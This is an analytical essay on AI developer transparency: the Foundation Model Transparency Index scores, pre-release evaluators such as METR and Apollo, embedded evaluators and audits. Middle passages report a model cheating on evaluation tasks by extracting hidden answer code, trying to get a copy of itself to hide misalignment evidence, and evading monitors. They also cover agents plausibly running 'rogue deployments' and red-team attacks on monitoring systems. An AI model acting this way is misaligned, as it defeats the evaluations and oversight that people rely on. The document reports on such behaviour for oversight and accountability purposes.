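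For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same indicators and the same standard for awarding a point, but asked the companies to supply the information. They approached 19 companies, and 14 wrote reports covering all 100 indicators. These reports could include previously unpublished facts. After seeing its first scores, a company could argue, clarify or disclose more over several weeks of emails and video calls. It therefore knew which missing facts had lost it points and could supply them before the scores were published.

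In the first two rounds, a company could earn the point for capabilities with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) decided that descriptions as broad as "text generation" were not useful, so *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically optimized the model for after its initial training. A developer that writes "our model can summarize, translate and write code" would probably have earned the point before, but would now also have to say which of these it had specifically optimized for. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 round earned the point.

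A company earns a point for disclosing something, whether or not the disclosure is right. In 2024, Writer, which sells AI to businesses, reported that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days and used 910,000 chip-hours in total. Running that many chips for that long would use about 1.8 million chip-hours, so either half the chips were idle or one of the figures is wrong.

### What companies revealed when asked

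The table shows the nine companies that the researchers scored in both 2024 and 2025. The last column shows each company's 2025 points on the ten indicators about risks and safeguards.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Risks and safeguards, 2025 (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | 9 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | 6 |
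| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | 7 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | 3 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | 7 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | 1 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | 1 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from companies disclosing more. The eight companies in both of the first two rounds gained 19 points on average, so changes in which companies were scored explain little of the 21-point increase. On average, companies revealed new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to their scores. The remaining gain of about 7 points could come from newer models with better documentation, or from facts that were already public in 2023 but that the researchers had missed.

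The new information is unusually good evidence that outside demand can produce disclosure, because the researchers asked for specific items and the companies supplied them in reports written for that purpose. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process, though the model was already out when the researchers scored it in 2023. It seems very unlikely that the company was about to publish the card anyway.

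Three companies' scores are easier to compare because they chose the same model in both rounds and the indicators had not changed. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Meta gained 6 and OpenAI gained 1. The request had a very large effect on AI21 Labs, a small company with a low score, and almost none on OpenAI, the developer of GPT-4. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-generated content because the tool was not accurate enough.

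A bad score in 2023 seems to have mattered less than the request for a report in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues compare the Index with an earlier audit of face recognition software. Three companies that researchers had criticized a year before that audit had greatly reduced the gaps in accuracy between demographic groups, while two companies new to the audit still had large gaps. If the Index had worked the same way, companies scored in 2023 should have done much better in 2024 than the newcomers, but they did only one point better. The difference may be small partly because three of the six newcomers had released their models' weights, compared with three of the other eight companies, and companies that do so tend to score higher. The newcomers may also have prepared for the Index after seeing what happened to others.

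Much of the new information was easy to give. The largest share concerned the workers who create training data, mainly because several companies stated that they used no outside workers for this. Companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they held back other facts for reasons including lawsuits and trade secrets. Some did not have the information and would have had to pay to produce it, or needed a cloud provider to supply it. Large companies had to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before releasing anything.

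### How much of the 2025 fall is real

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the third round on December 9, 2025. The title is too sweeping, because about two-thirds of the 17-point fall in the average score came from a change in which companies were scored. The average for the nine companies in the table fell 6 points, from 55 to 49. The five companies that left after 2024 averaged about 63, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

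The test also became harder. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the other 36 were revised, split or merged versions of old ones. A company could therefore publish as much as before and still lose points. The nine unchanged indicators would allow a direct comparison. Wan and colleagues describe how some of the answers on these indicators changed, but they don't give the companies' total scores on them.

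Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% in 2024. The researchers compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic and Mistral, from public sources. They used an AI agent to help search but judged the results themselves. These six companies scored 25 on average, compared with 54 for the seven that wrote their own reports.

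Some of that gap comes from the method, since the researchers could not include facts that a company had never published. But the six companies also seem to be less open. Wan and colleagues checked six indicators that a company can meet only by making something public, such as its terms of use or the model's weights. Companies that wrote their own reports met 4.6 of these on average, and the others met 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the one in total scores, so who wrote the report probably affects the total score a good deal.

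The average score of the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years went from 56 to 54, which is hardly a decline given the harder indicators. But individual companies' scores moved a lot in both directions. IBM and Writer gained a combined 47 points, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. Mistral lost the most, 37 points, but its loss is also the hardest to interpret because the company had switched its flagship from an open-weight model to a closed one and had stopped writing its own report.

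The best evidence of a real decline comes from facts that companies once disclosed and then stopped disclosing. AI21 Labs disclosed how much training data, computing power and energy went into its 2024 flagship model, but none of these for the next one. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta said it used 16,000 chips for Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours.

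Some of the lost information was about safety. In its technical report on Llama 2, Meta listed the kinds of harmful content that the model should avoid. It published no technical report on Llama 4 and made no similar disclosure for that model. In its system card for GPT-4, OpenAI explained how its staff and software detected misuse, and when it would warn, suspend or ban users. It disclosed far less about enforcement in its card for o3. Stricter scoring cannot explain these changes, but they are examples the researchers selected, not a count.

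Any gains the Index produced in 2024 therefore did not last at most of the leading developers. Six companies took part in all three rounds. AI21 Labs and Amazon, which had two of the three lowest scores in 2023, were still 41 and 27 points above those scores in 2025. The average for the other four (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) fell from 44.5 in 2023 to 38 in 2025. Each report covers one model, so a company has to decide again whether to answer the questions when it releases the next one.

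No 2026 edition seems to have appeared. In July 2026, Stanford CRFM still listed the December 2025 paper as the latest, and Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) is the journal version of that study. Any increase in openness about training data in the next edition will be hard to credit to the scoring, because the EU's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of that data. But Wan and colleagues say that the 2023 Index contributed to the Act's transparency rules, so the researchers may deserve some credit for disclosures made under the Act.

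### Why the largest developers rank in the middle

The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the 2025 round (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked between fourth and ninth out of 13. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. This is consistent with Amazon's history, since it came last in 2023 with 12 points, then wrote a report the next year and rose to 41. Meta is an exception, because it fell from first place in 2023 to ninth in 2025 and apparently accepted the lower rank.

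The five companies could also have similar scores because they are in similar positions. They build expensive models whose details would interest competitors, and they have the staff to write detailed policies. Such companies would probably say little about data and computing power and more about rules for users, which would put their totals somewhere in the middle even if none of them cared about its rank. The five did score well below the other companies on upstream indicators and slightly above them on downstream ones. Their responses in 2025 also fit this explanation. Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators, while Google acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 30 and Amazon did so for 33.

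The same five companies moved to the middle of the 2025 ranking partly because the researchers added Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored lower. Among the nine companies in the table, the five rank fourth to eighth, with only Mistral below them.

The next edition could help decide between these explanations. If large developers dislike low ranks, Meta should disclose more than it did in 2025. If their scores depend mainly on secrecy and the size of their policy teams, Meta's rank should have little effect on how much it discloses.

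### Why companies that sell to businesses score higher

Wan and colleagues also compared companies by their customers. They classed a company as business-focused if it sold programmers direct access to its flagship model but had no consumer app, consumer-focused if it had only the app, and hybrid if it had both. The four business-focused companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68, the seven hybrids averaged 30, and the two consumer-focused companies (Meta and Midjourney) averaged 22.5.

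The researchers' explanation is that business customers need to know more, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on that model's risks. There is some direct evidence for this, as some developers told Bommasani and colleagues in 2024 that they were taking part because customers had asked about the transparency of their products. IBM also advertises its Granite models as trustworthy enough for business use, so a high score helps it sell them.

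But customers' needs cannot easily explain why the gap is so recent. Two of the business-focused companies, AI21 Labs and Amazon, were near the bottom in 2023. Among the nine companies in the table, the business-focused ones averaged 59 in 2024 and the other five averaged 52. In 2025, the averages were 68 and 34. Most of the change came from IBM and Writer improving while Meta's and Mistral's scores fell sharply. It seems unlikely that business customers began wanting so much more information within 18 months.

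Selection explains part of the gap. All four business-focused companies had volunteered to write a report, while the other two groups included six companies that had not. Among volunteers alone, the business-focused companies still average 68, but the others (Google, Meta and OpenAI) average 36 instead of the 29 for all nine, which shrinks the gap from 39 points to 32. Some companies also refused to take part and received no score, including one that considered this sort of transparency inappropriate for a company focused on business customers. The business average might well have been lower if the researchers had scored that company anyway.

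The scoring rules may also favor business-focused companies. In 2025, a company could earn a point by explaining that it lacked a piece of information and naming the party that had it. IBM and Writer said they lacked information from their customers about how much people used their models and for what purposes. IBM scored 80% on usage data and Writer scored 100%, although no company gave detailed figures for how much people used its flagship model. Rewarding companies for being honest about a gap has some value, but readers still learn little about how people use the models.

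IBM and Writer may also have less reason to be secretive. IBM estimated the cost of its Granite model at $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million. A company that isn't competing to build the most powerful model loses less by describing how it trained its own. Business-focused companies led the rest by the most on upstream indicators, where they earned about five times as many points. IBM also took the exercise seriously, and almost all its answers followed the format of the researchers' examples. Its answers contain facts that no other company disclosed, though the matching format could be a sign that IBM was writing for the checklist.

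The comparison includes only four business-focused companies, one of which scored below Anthropic and Google, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. It is also weak evidence of how much buyers contribute to public disclosure. Some companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they were more open with customers than they could be in public, which suggests that buyers often get information privately.

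### How much of the Index is about safety

Most of the Index has little to do with safety. By a strict count, 16 of the 100 indicators in 2025 cover a model's risks, tests of those risks, safeguards or incidents. They include the ten in the table's last column, plus thresholds for unacceptable risk, reports of security and misuse incidents, and protections against attacks on products built with the model. A looser count that adds bug bounties, whistleblower policies and rules on acceptable use comes to about 30. None of the 34 upstream indicators is about safety in this sense, although some, such as those on training data, may help outsiders investigate safety.

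The total score is a poor guide to safety disclosure. OpenAI came seventh overall in 2025, but it tied with Anthropic for second place, behind IBM, on the ten indicators about risks and safeguards. Writer came second overall but met only four of the ten. Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI met none of them.

The rise in 2024 was also much weaker on safety than the total suggests. Five indicators at the time covered safeguards built into the model. Of the eight companies in both rounds, only AI21 Labs met more of them in 2024 than in 2023, and the other seven met the same number. Scores on risks rose more, but companies mostly chose the easier items. Twelve of the 14 companies described their model's risks in 2024, but only five had published tests for unintentional harm, such as bias, and four for deliberate misuse.

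The 2025 results were similar. Nine of the 13 companies listed the risks they had considered, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Eight listed their safeguards, and three of those (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence on how well the safeguards worked. Only IBM gave outsiders enough information to repeat its risk tests. The Index records whether such results exist, so a thorough test earns a company the same point as a superficial one that meets the standard.

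Protection of model weights may be the exception. When Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence on the White House commitments at the end of 2024, they found none on protecting weights for 11 of 16 companies. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the Index described their measures against theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had each cited commercial secrecy or security as a reason to withhold other information. The two studies cover different companies and use different standards. Wan and colleagues attribute some of the improvement to their own process, because some companies made new disclosures during it, but they do not say how many. A specific request appears to have led companies to disclose safety information that several had treated as too sensitive to publish.

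## Evaluators admitted before release

Unlike the Transparency Index's scorers, evaluators with pre-deployment access can run their own tests on the model, and so find errors that nobody would find by reading the system card. But the developer decides whether to admit them and usually has some control over what they publish.

### From occasional to regular testing

In 2024, critics complained that AI companies hardly used external evaluators. METR had tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access to a new model since. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* supports the complaint, since it has no entry between March 2023 and August 2024.

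The list then shows 11 evaluations in partnership with developers, all of models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The latest was of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR also published three evaluations of Chinese models, without the developers' involvement. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Google often mentions outside testers without naming them, and that Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent about external testing. They knew of no outside pre-deployment tests of Chinese models. So the 2024 complaint is out of date for OpenAI and Anthropic but still partly fair for the other developers.

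The critics probably deserve little of the credit for developers letting evaluators test models before release. Companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would allow external testing, and the British and American governments had set up institutes to do some of it.

### The terms of access

Evaluators now see more of each model than they did in 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes a caveat from the GPT-4 tests that a reliable judgment would require experiments on the final version of the model and the ability to train it further. For the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) reported in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final version, a "railfree" version (apparently without the usual safeguards) and the raw text of the model's reasoning.

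OpenAI also answered a questionnaire for METR. METR had used a similar checklist for GPT-5 in 2025, and its *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. Such answers provide information that testing cannot, but METR has to trust the developer to answer honestly.

Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks to test a model and often get only days. For GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI an interim report on August 1, 2025, according to Lucas Sato, a METR employee, and published its evaluation on August 7. Technical problems take up some of the available time. Developers may limit how many questions an evaluator can send, update the model halfway through a test, or switch to a weaker version when their computers are overloaded, and the evaluator can't always tell.

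The evaluators are also small. Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. The UK's AI Security Institute was much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had far fewer resources. Both institutes have had relatively deep access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. CAISI has since made agreements with more developers, but public details about them have reportedly disappeared. Without those details, a reader who sees CAISI's name in a system card can't tell whether CAISI was free to object in public.

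Taxpayers fund the government institutes. Private evaluators generally rely on philanthropy and payments from AI companies. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free access to their models, including for its other research. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

Evaluators' right to publish varies more. The table compares METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol with those for a pilot involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The last two rows cover newer arrangements in which evaluators work inside the company, reported in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

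| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | What the developer can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model with and without safeguards, its reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to questions | Any conclusion that depends on non-public information |
| METR's pilot with four companies, February to March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, and how it used and monitored them | Any non-public fact about the company, or everything non-public if it withdraws |
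| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Confidential evidence, and what staff say if OpenAI won't confirm it and Apollo can't establish it independently |

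OpenAI had more power over the Sol report than it appears to have used. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone after the review. The cuts Sato listed from the GPT-5 report were similarly modest and included details of the checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. But METR warned readers not to treat the Sol evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions.

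In the pilot, a company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. If a company had joined, disliked METR's private findings and withdrawn, readers could not have distinguished it from one that had never taken part. This gives readers less reason to infer bad news from a company's silence, and unraveling depends on that inference.

### What outside tests add

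METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates what an evaluator can contribute. METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does; over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success; and 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, if it left out those attempts. METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. A developer could have accurately reported only the 11-hour figure, with a confidence interval, and readers would not have known how unreliable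 it was.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion partly on the general trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion was therefore less independent than the measurements, though METR acknowledged this.

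METR's discussion of misbehavior is also more useful than a simple verdict. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught this behavior, because the same monitoring would probably catch worse behavior too. But METR said it could become more worried if later models appeared to misbehave less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It added that traditional testing before release could not settle this, because evaluators don't get deep enough access to the company's systems. Five months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card reported that the new Astra was better than its predecessor at evading some monitors.

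In Anthropic's documents, an outsider's contribution can change from one report to the next. The Opus 5.5 system card mentions agreement from outside the company, but METR's disagreements with Anthropic are easier to find in METR's separate reviews of the company's risk reports.

The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded in October 2025 that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. METR saw an unredacted copy, agreed with the conclusion, and judged the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). That last judgment is valuable because ordinary readers can't make it themselves. But METR can't be credited with prompting the report, which Anthropic described as practice for possible obligations under its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

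In March 2026, METR (2026) was more critical of the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low, but said several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Customers who adopted the model at launch did not have the review or this track record to rely on.

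The sharpest disagreement came in May, over Anthropic's claim in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The models had reached the ceiling on most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In that detailed public review, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's position.

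METR reviewed two versions of each 2026 report. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed a version dated February 11 and another that it received on March 3, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the second. In May, METR (2026) likewise expected Anthropic to update its public report on automated research. Each time, METR published its reviews of both versions, with an appendix comparing the reviews. Readers can therefore see something close to what Anthropic would have disclosed without the evaluator, which is normally impossible. Some of the revisions may have been Anthropic's own idea, but this is still among the best evidence that evaluators make developers' reports more informative.

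METR's influence on the August 2026 Risk Report is harder to trace. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had still described its most capable generally available model as posing very low alignment risk. METR's criticism may have contributed to the change, but so may the incidents Anthropic uncovered that summer.

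According to the blog, the rating for automated research stayed at "low" and Anthropic sounded less sure of it. METR had described the February rating as "very low". Unless Anthropic changed the rating in between, one of these accounts is wrong, so the ratings don't show whether Anthropic gave way. METR also reviewed the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research, but it published those reviews on October 20 and November 5, more than two months after the report. It published its summary of the Opus 5.5 tests on the date of the card.

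### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Both companies have since acted on their pledges, but on different terms.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays for this directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The choice also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's own criteria, such as that evaluators should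 not hold shares in the developer or receive funding from it, as reported in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

METR's arrangement, which followed in October, is much stronger. Six of its researchers got company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk. METR can tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed from a report and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic has created three levels of evaluator, and METR was at first the only one at the top level. Evaluators at the bottom level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. The evaluators behind an "external evaluation" mentioned in an Anthropic card could therefore have had very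 different degrees of freedom.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo planned to put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, a large commitment for an organization that had perhaps 20 employees in January. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Because Apollo announced these claims in advance, readers can tell if its two planned reports leave one out.

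OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that access based on each evaluation's needs falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

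These arrangements are too new for anyone to know whether embedded evaluators make system cards more informative. Shorter visits have produced findings that a developer would have little reason to volunteer. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported similar results from a three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a Redwood Research employee also took part.

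### Would an evaluator risk losing access?

An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can make evaluators soften their criticism, even without an explicit threat. The usual reply is that evaluators can protect themselves by securing the right to publish and getting their funding from sources other than the developer.

METR's pilot with the four companies is a useful test of that reply because it had both protections. METR accepted no payment, and no company could veto the public report. METR still acknowledged that its need for good relationships had affected its decisions. It offered companies the silent exit, set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies on safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly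 relevant to its main assessment.

None of this means that METR hid a serious danger. It stood by its worrying conclusion that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, although they could not have made them highly robust. METR also publicly criticized Anthropic's February report, and five months later Anthropic gave it deeper access than any other evaluator. Softening seems to affect comparisons, minor criticisms and arguments over redactions more than the main conclusion. The missing comparisons could matter a good deal to a buyer choosing between developers.

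Publication rights also do little for an evaluator if the developer's staff are afraid to talk to it. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Apollo is exposed to the same problem because its use of what staff say is limited, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement.

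Developers have legitimate reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with employee-level access is a more attractive target than one with access only to public models.

The remaining weakness is that access is voluntary. Outside funding keeps an evaluator solvent if a developer drops it, and publication rights let it report what it has already seen, but neither gives it access to the developer's next model.

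### Audits as a duty

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to four layers of control, and the third is an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the company's controls work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. The accord creates no legal duty and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, sets no common auditor or testing method. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the administration's AI task force has since set a deadline for the external auditor.

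A company could therefore comply with the accord by hiring a lenient auditor whose findings go only to its board. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is fair, although her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter standards.

Brundage and colleagues had already proposed an answer, a nonprofit body with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also define four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit proves. The first matches the best practice of early 2026. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organization instead of one model. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, but at the fourth,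 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to the second level than to the first, though an audit would also need an agreed standard for judging the company.

Who should pay for audits is less settled. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators, large customers or an industry levy could fund them, but don't recommend any one model because there is so little evidence. They also warn against mixing audits with other business. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The comparison with Accenture is uncomfortable, though nobody has shown that Accenture's judgment has suffered.

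The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, though Meta has not signed it, according to Brundage and colleagues. Illinois will go further by requiring audits from 2028. A legal duty stops a developer from turning every auditor away, but auditors may not report truthfully while the companies they audit choose and pay them, as in Gujarat. How much the public learns from the Illinois audits will probably depend on who selects the auditors and how much of their findings people outside the company can read.

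## Evaluators working without the developer's help

Once a model is on sale, evaluators can test it without an invitation and publish what they find. They see much less than evaluators whom developers give access before release, and the companies' terms of service can restrict their testing. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected researchers who look for flaws in good faith. Under these policies, researchers could not, for example, try to bypass the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to look for threats to national security. The policies may have changed since the brief came out in February 2025.

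Outsiders still publish many tests. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 reports that developers published at a model's release with 248 later sources, such as academic papers and leaderboards. The abstract calls all 248 third-party, but 17 came entirely from developers and another 20 mixed developers' results on their own models with results on other companies' models.

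The study covers seven topics. Four are risks of the model itself: bias, toxic or otherwise sensitive content, worse performance for some groups of people, and privacy. The other three are environmental impact, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. The study excludes biosecurity and similar tests of dangerous capabilities, including those that METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute ran with developers. Even extensive reporting on biological weapons would therefore not raise a developer's score.

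### What the scores mean

Each report got a score from 0 to 3 on each topic, depending on how much detail it gave. The examples in the table are invented.

| Score | What the report contains | Example for gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or only general remarks | "We build AI responsibly." |
| 1 | A vague mention | "We check our models for gender bias." |
| 2 | A concrete result with little about the method | "The model gave unbiased answers to 82% of questions on a standard gender-bias test." |
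| 3 | Enough about the method to understand or repeat the test | The same result, plus the questions, the prompts, how the testers graded the answers, and a warning that they tested only in English |

A developer could earn 1 point for environmental and financial cost just by stating which chips it used and for how long, since readers could make a rough estimate from those facts.

Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. When two of them scored the same item, they gave it the same score 85.4% of the time. The volunteers did not judge the quality of the tests, so a badly designed bias test could earn a 3 if the report described it fully.

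### Why the gap looks larger than it is

Developers' own results averaged 0.77, and third-party results averaged 2.64. The paper's earlier version gave 0.72 and 2.62, but the later figures fit the topic averages in the study's appendix better. Outsiders probably do report in more detail, but the two averages treat unaddressed topics differently. The researchers scored every release report on all seven topics, and two-thirds of the 1,302 scores were zeros. An outsider got no score for a topic it never studied. Release reports averaged about 1.7 on the topics they addressed.

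Reuel and colleagues also chose third-party studies in a way that favored detail. They kept only peer-reviewed papers, and reviewers expect authors to explain their methods. This excluded sources such as a blog post with one unexplained score, which would have lowered the third-party average. Papers that tested many models also counted many times. The third-party sources supplied about 2,700 results, or roughly 12 each, and one well-described study of 12 models could add twelve scores of 3.

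Both versions of the developers' average are also higher than the sector averages would suggest. Release reports averaged 0.56 for companies and for nonprofits, 0.36 for government-affiliated developers, and 0.77 for academic groups. Academic groups released very few of the models, so the average over all 186 releases was only about 0.55.

The difference comes from 191 results that developers published after release. These are 13% of developers' results, but they must have averaged about 2.2 to raise the overall average from 0.55 to 0.77, or about 1.8 to raise it to 0.72. Like the third-party results, they exist only where somebody had something to publish. On that basis, developers score much closer to outsiders, although they publish these fuller reports only after launch.

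A regression in the study controls for the year, the kind of organization, its location and whether it released the model's weights. Developers still report in less detail than outsiders on six of the seven topics, with no clear result for labor, which no outsider had evaluated. The regression cannot correct for how the researchers selected the papers. Reuel and colleagues provide better support in Evaluation Cards, where they found a similar gap on models and benchmarks that both developers and outsiders had tested.

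### What declined and what recovered

Developers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply. The average score across all models released each year, calculated from the study's quarterly figures, was about 1.6 in 2022, 0.6 in 2023 and 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025. The score for reporting on bias fell less, from about 0.9 in 2023 to 0.6 in both 2024 and 2025.

This may partly reflect which developers were releasing models, especially as the 2022 figures cover only 17 releases. Comparing a company with its own past avoids that problem. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early models up to Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues describe similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

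The companies differed more on environmental impact. Meta averaged 2.75 over eight releases, so it must have earned full marks for nearly all of them. Anthropic scored zero for all nine of its releases, so it had no environmental reporting to reduce.

The average score over all seven topics fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, its lowest since early 2022, then rose to 0.66 in the third, the last quarter in the data. The score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09, its highest since early 2023, while the score for environmental cost fell further, from 0.27 to 0.18. Only 11 models came out in that third quarter, so three reports with full marks on bias would be enough to produce most of the rise in that score. It is too early to call this a recovery, but the data no longer show reporting on bias getting steadily worse.

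### What interviewees said moves developers

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people, whom they describe as developers, about why developers do or don't report. Only five worked at for-profit companies. Two worked at nonprofits, two at universities and one at a civil society organization. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and, according to the interview guide, showed them charts of the trends before asking them to explain those trends. The answers provide a useful list of possible motives, but they can't show how common each one is.

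One company employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another mentioned compliance and wanting to reduce risk. Buyers and legislators can evidently give developers a reason to test, but a company that tests for its own purposes does not have to publish the results.

Fear of bad publicity can also lead companies to say less. A third company employee described the environment as a touchy subject on which companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". This makes sense only if companies expect silence to harm them less than an unflattering figure would, whereas unraveling requires them to expect the opposite. The employee who mentioned product adoption also said that the company played down bias because of the political climate. A developer may therefore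 stop reporting on a topic that it knows how to test.

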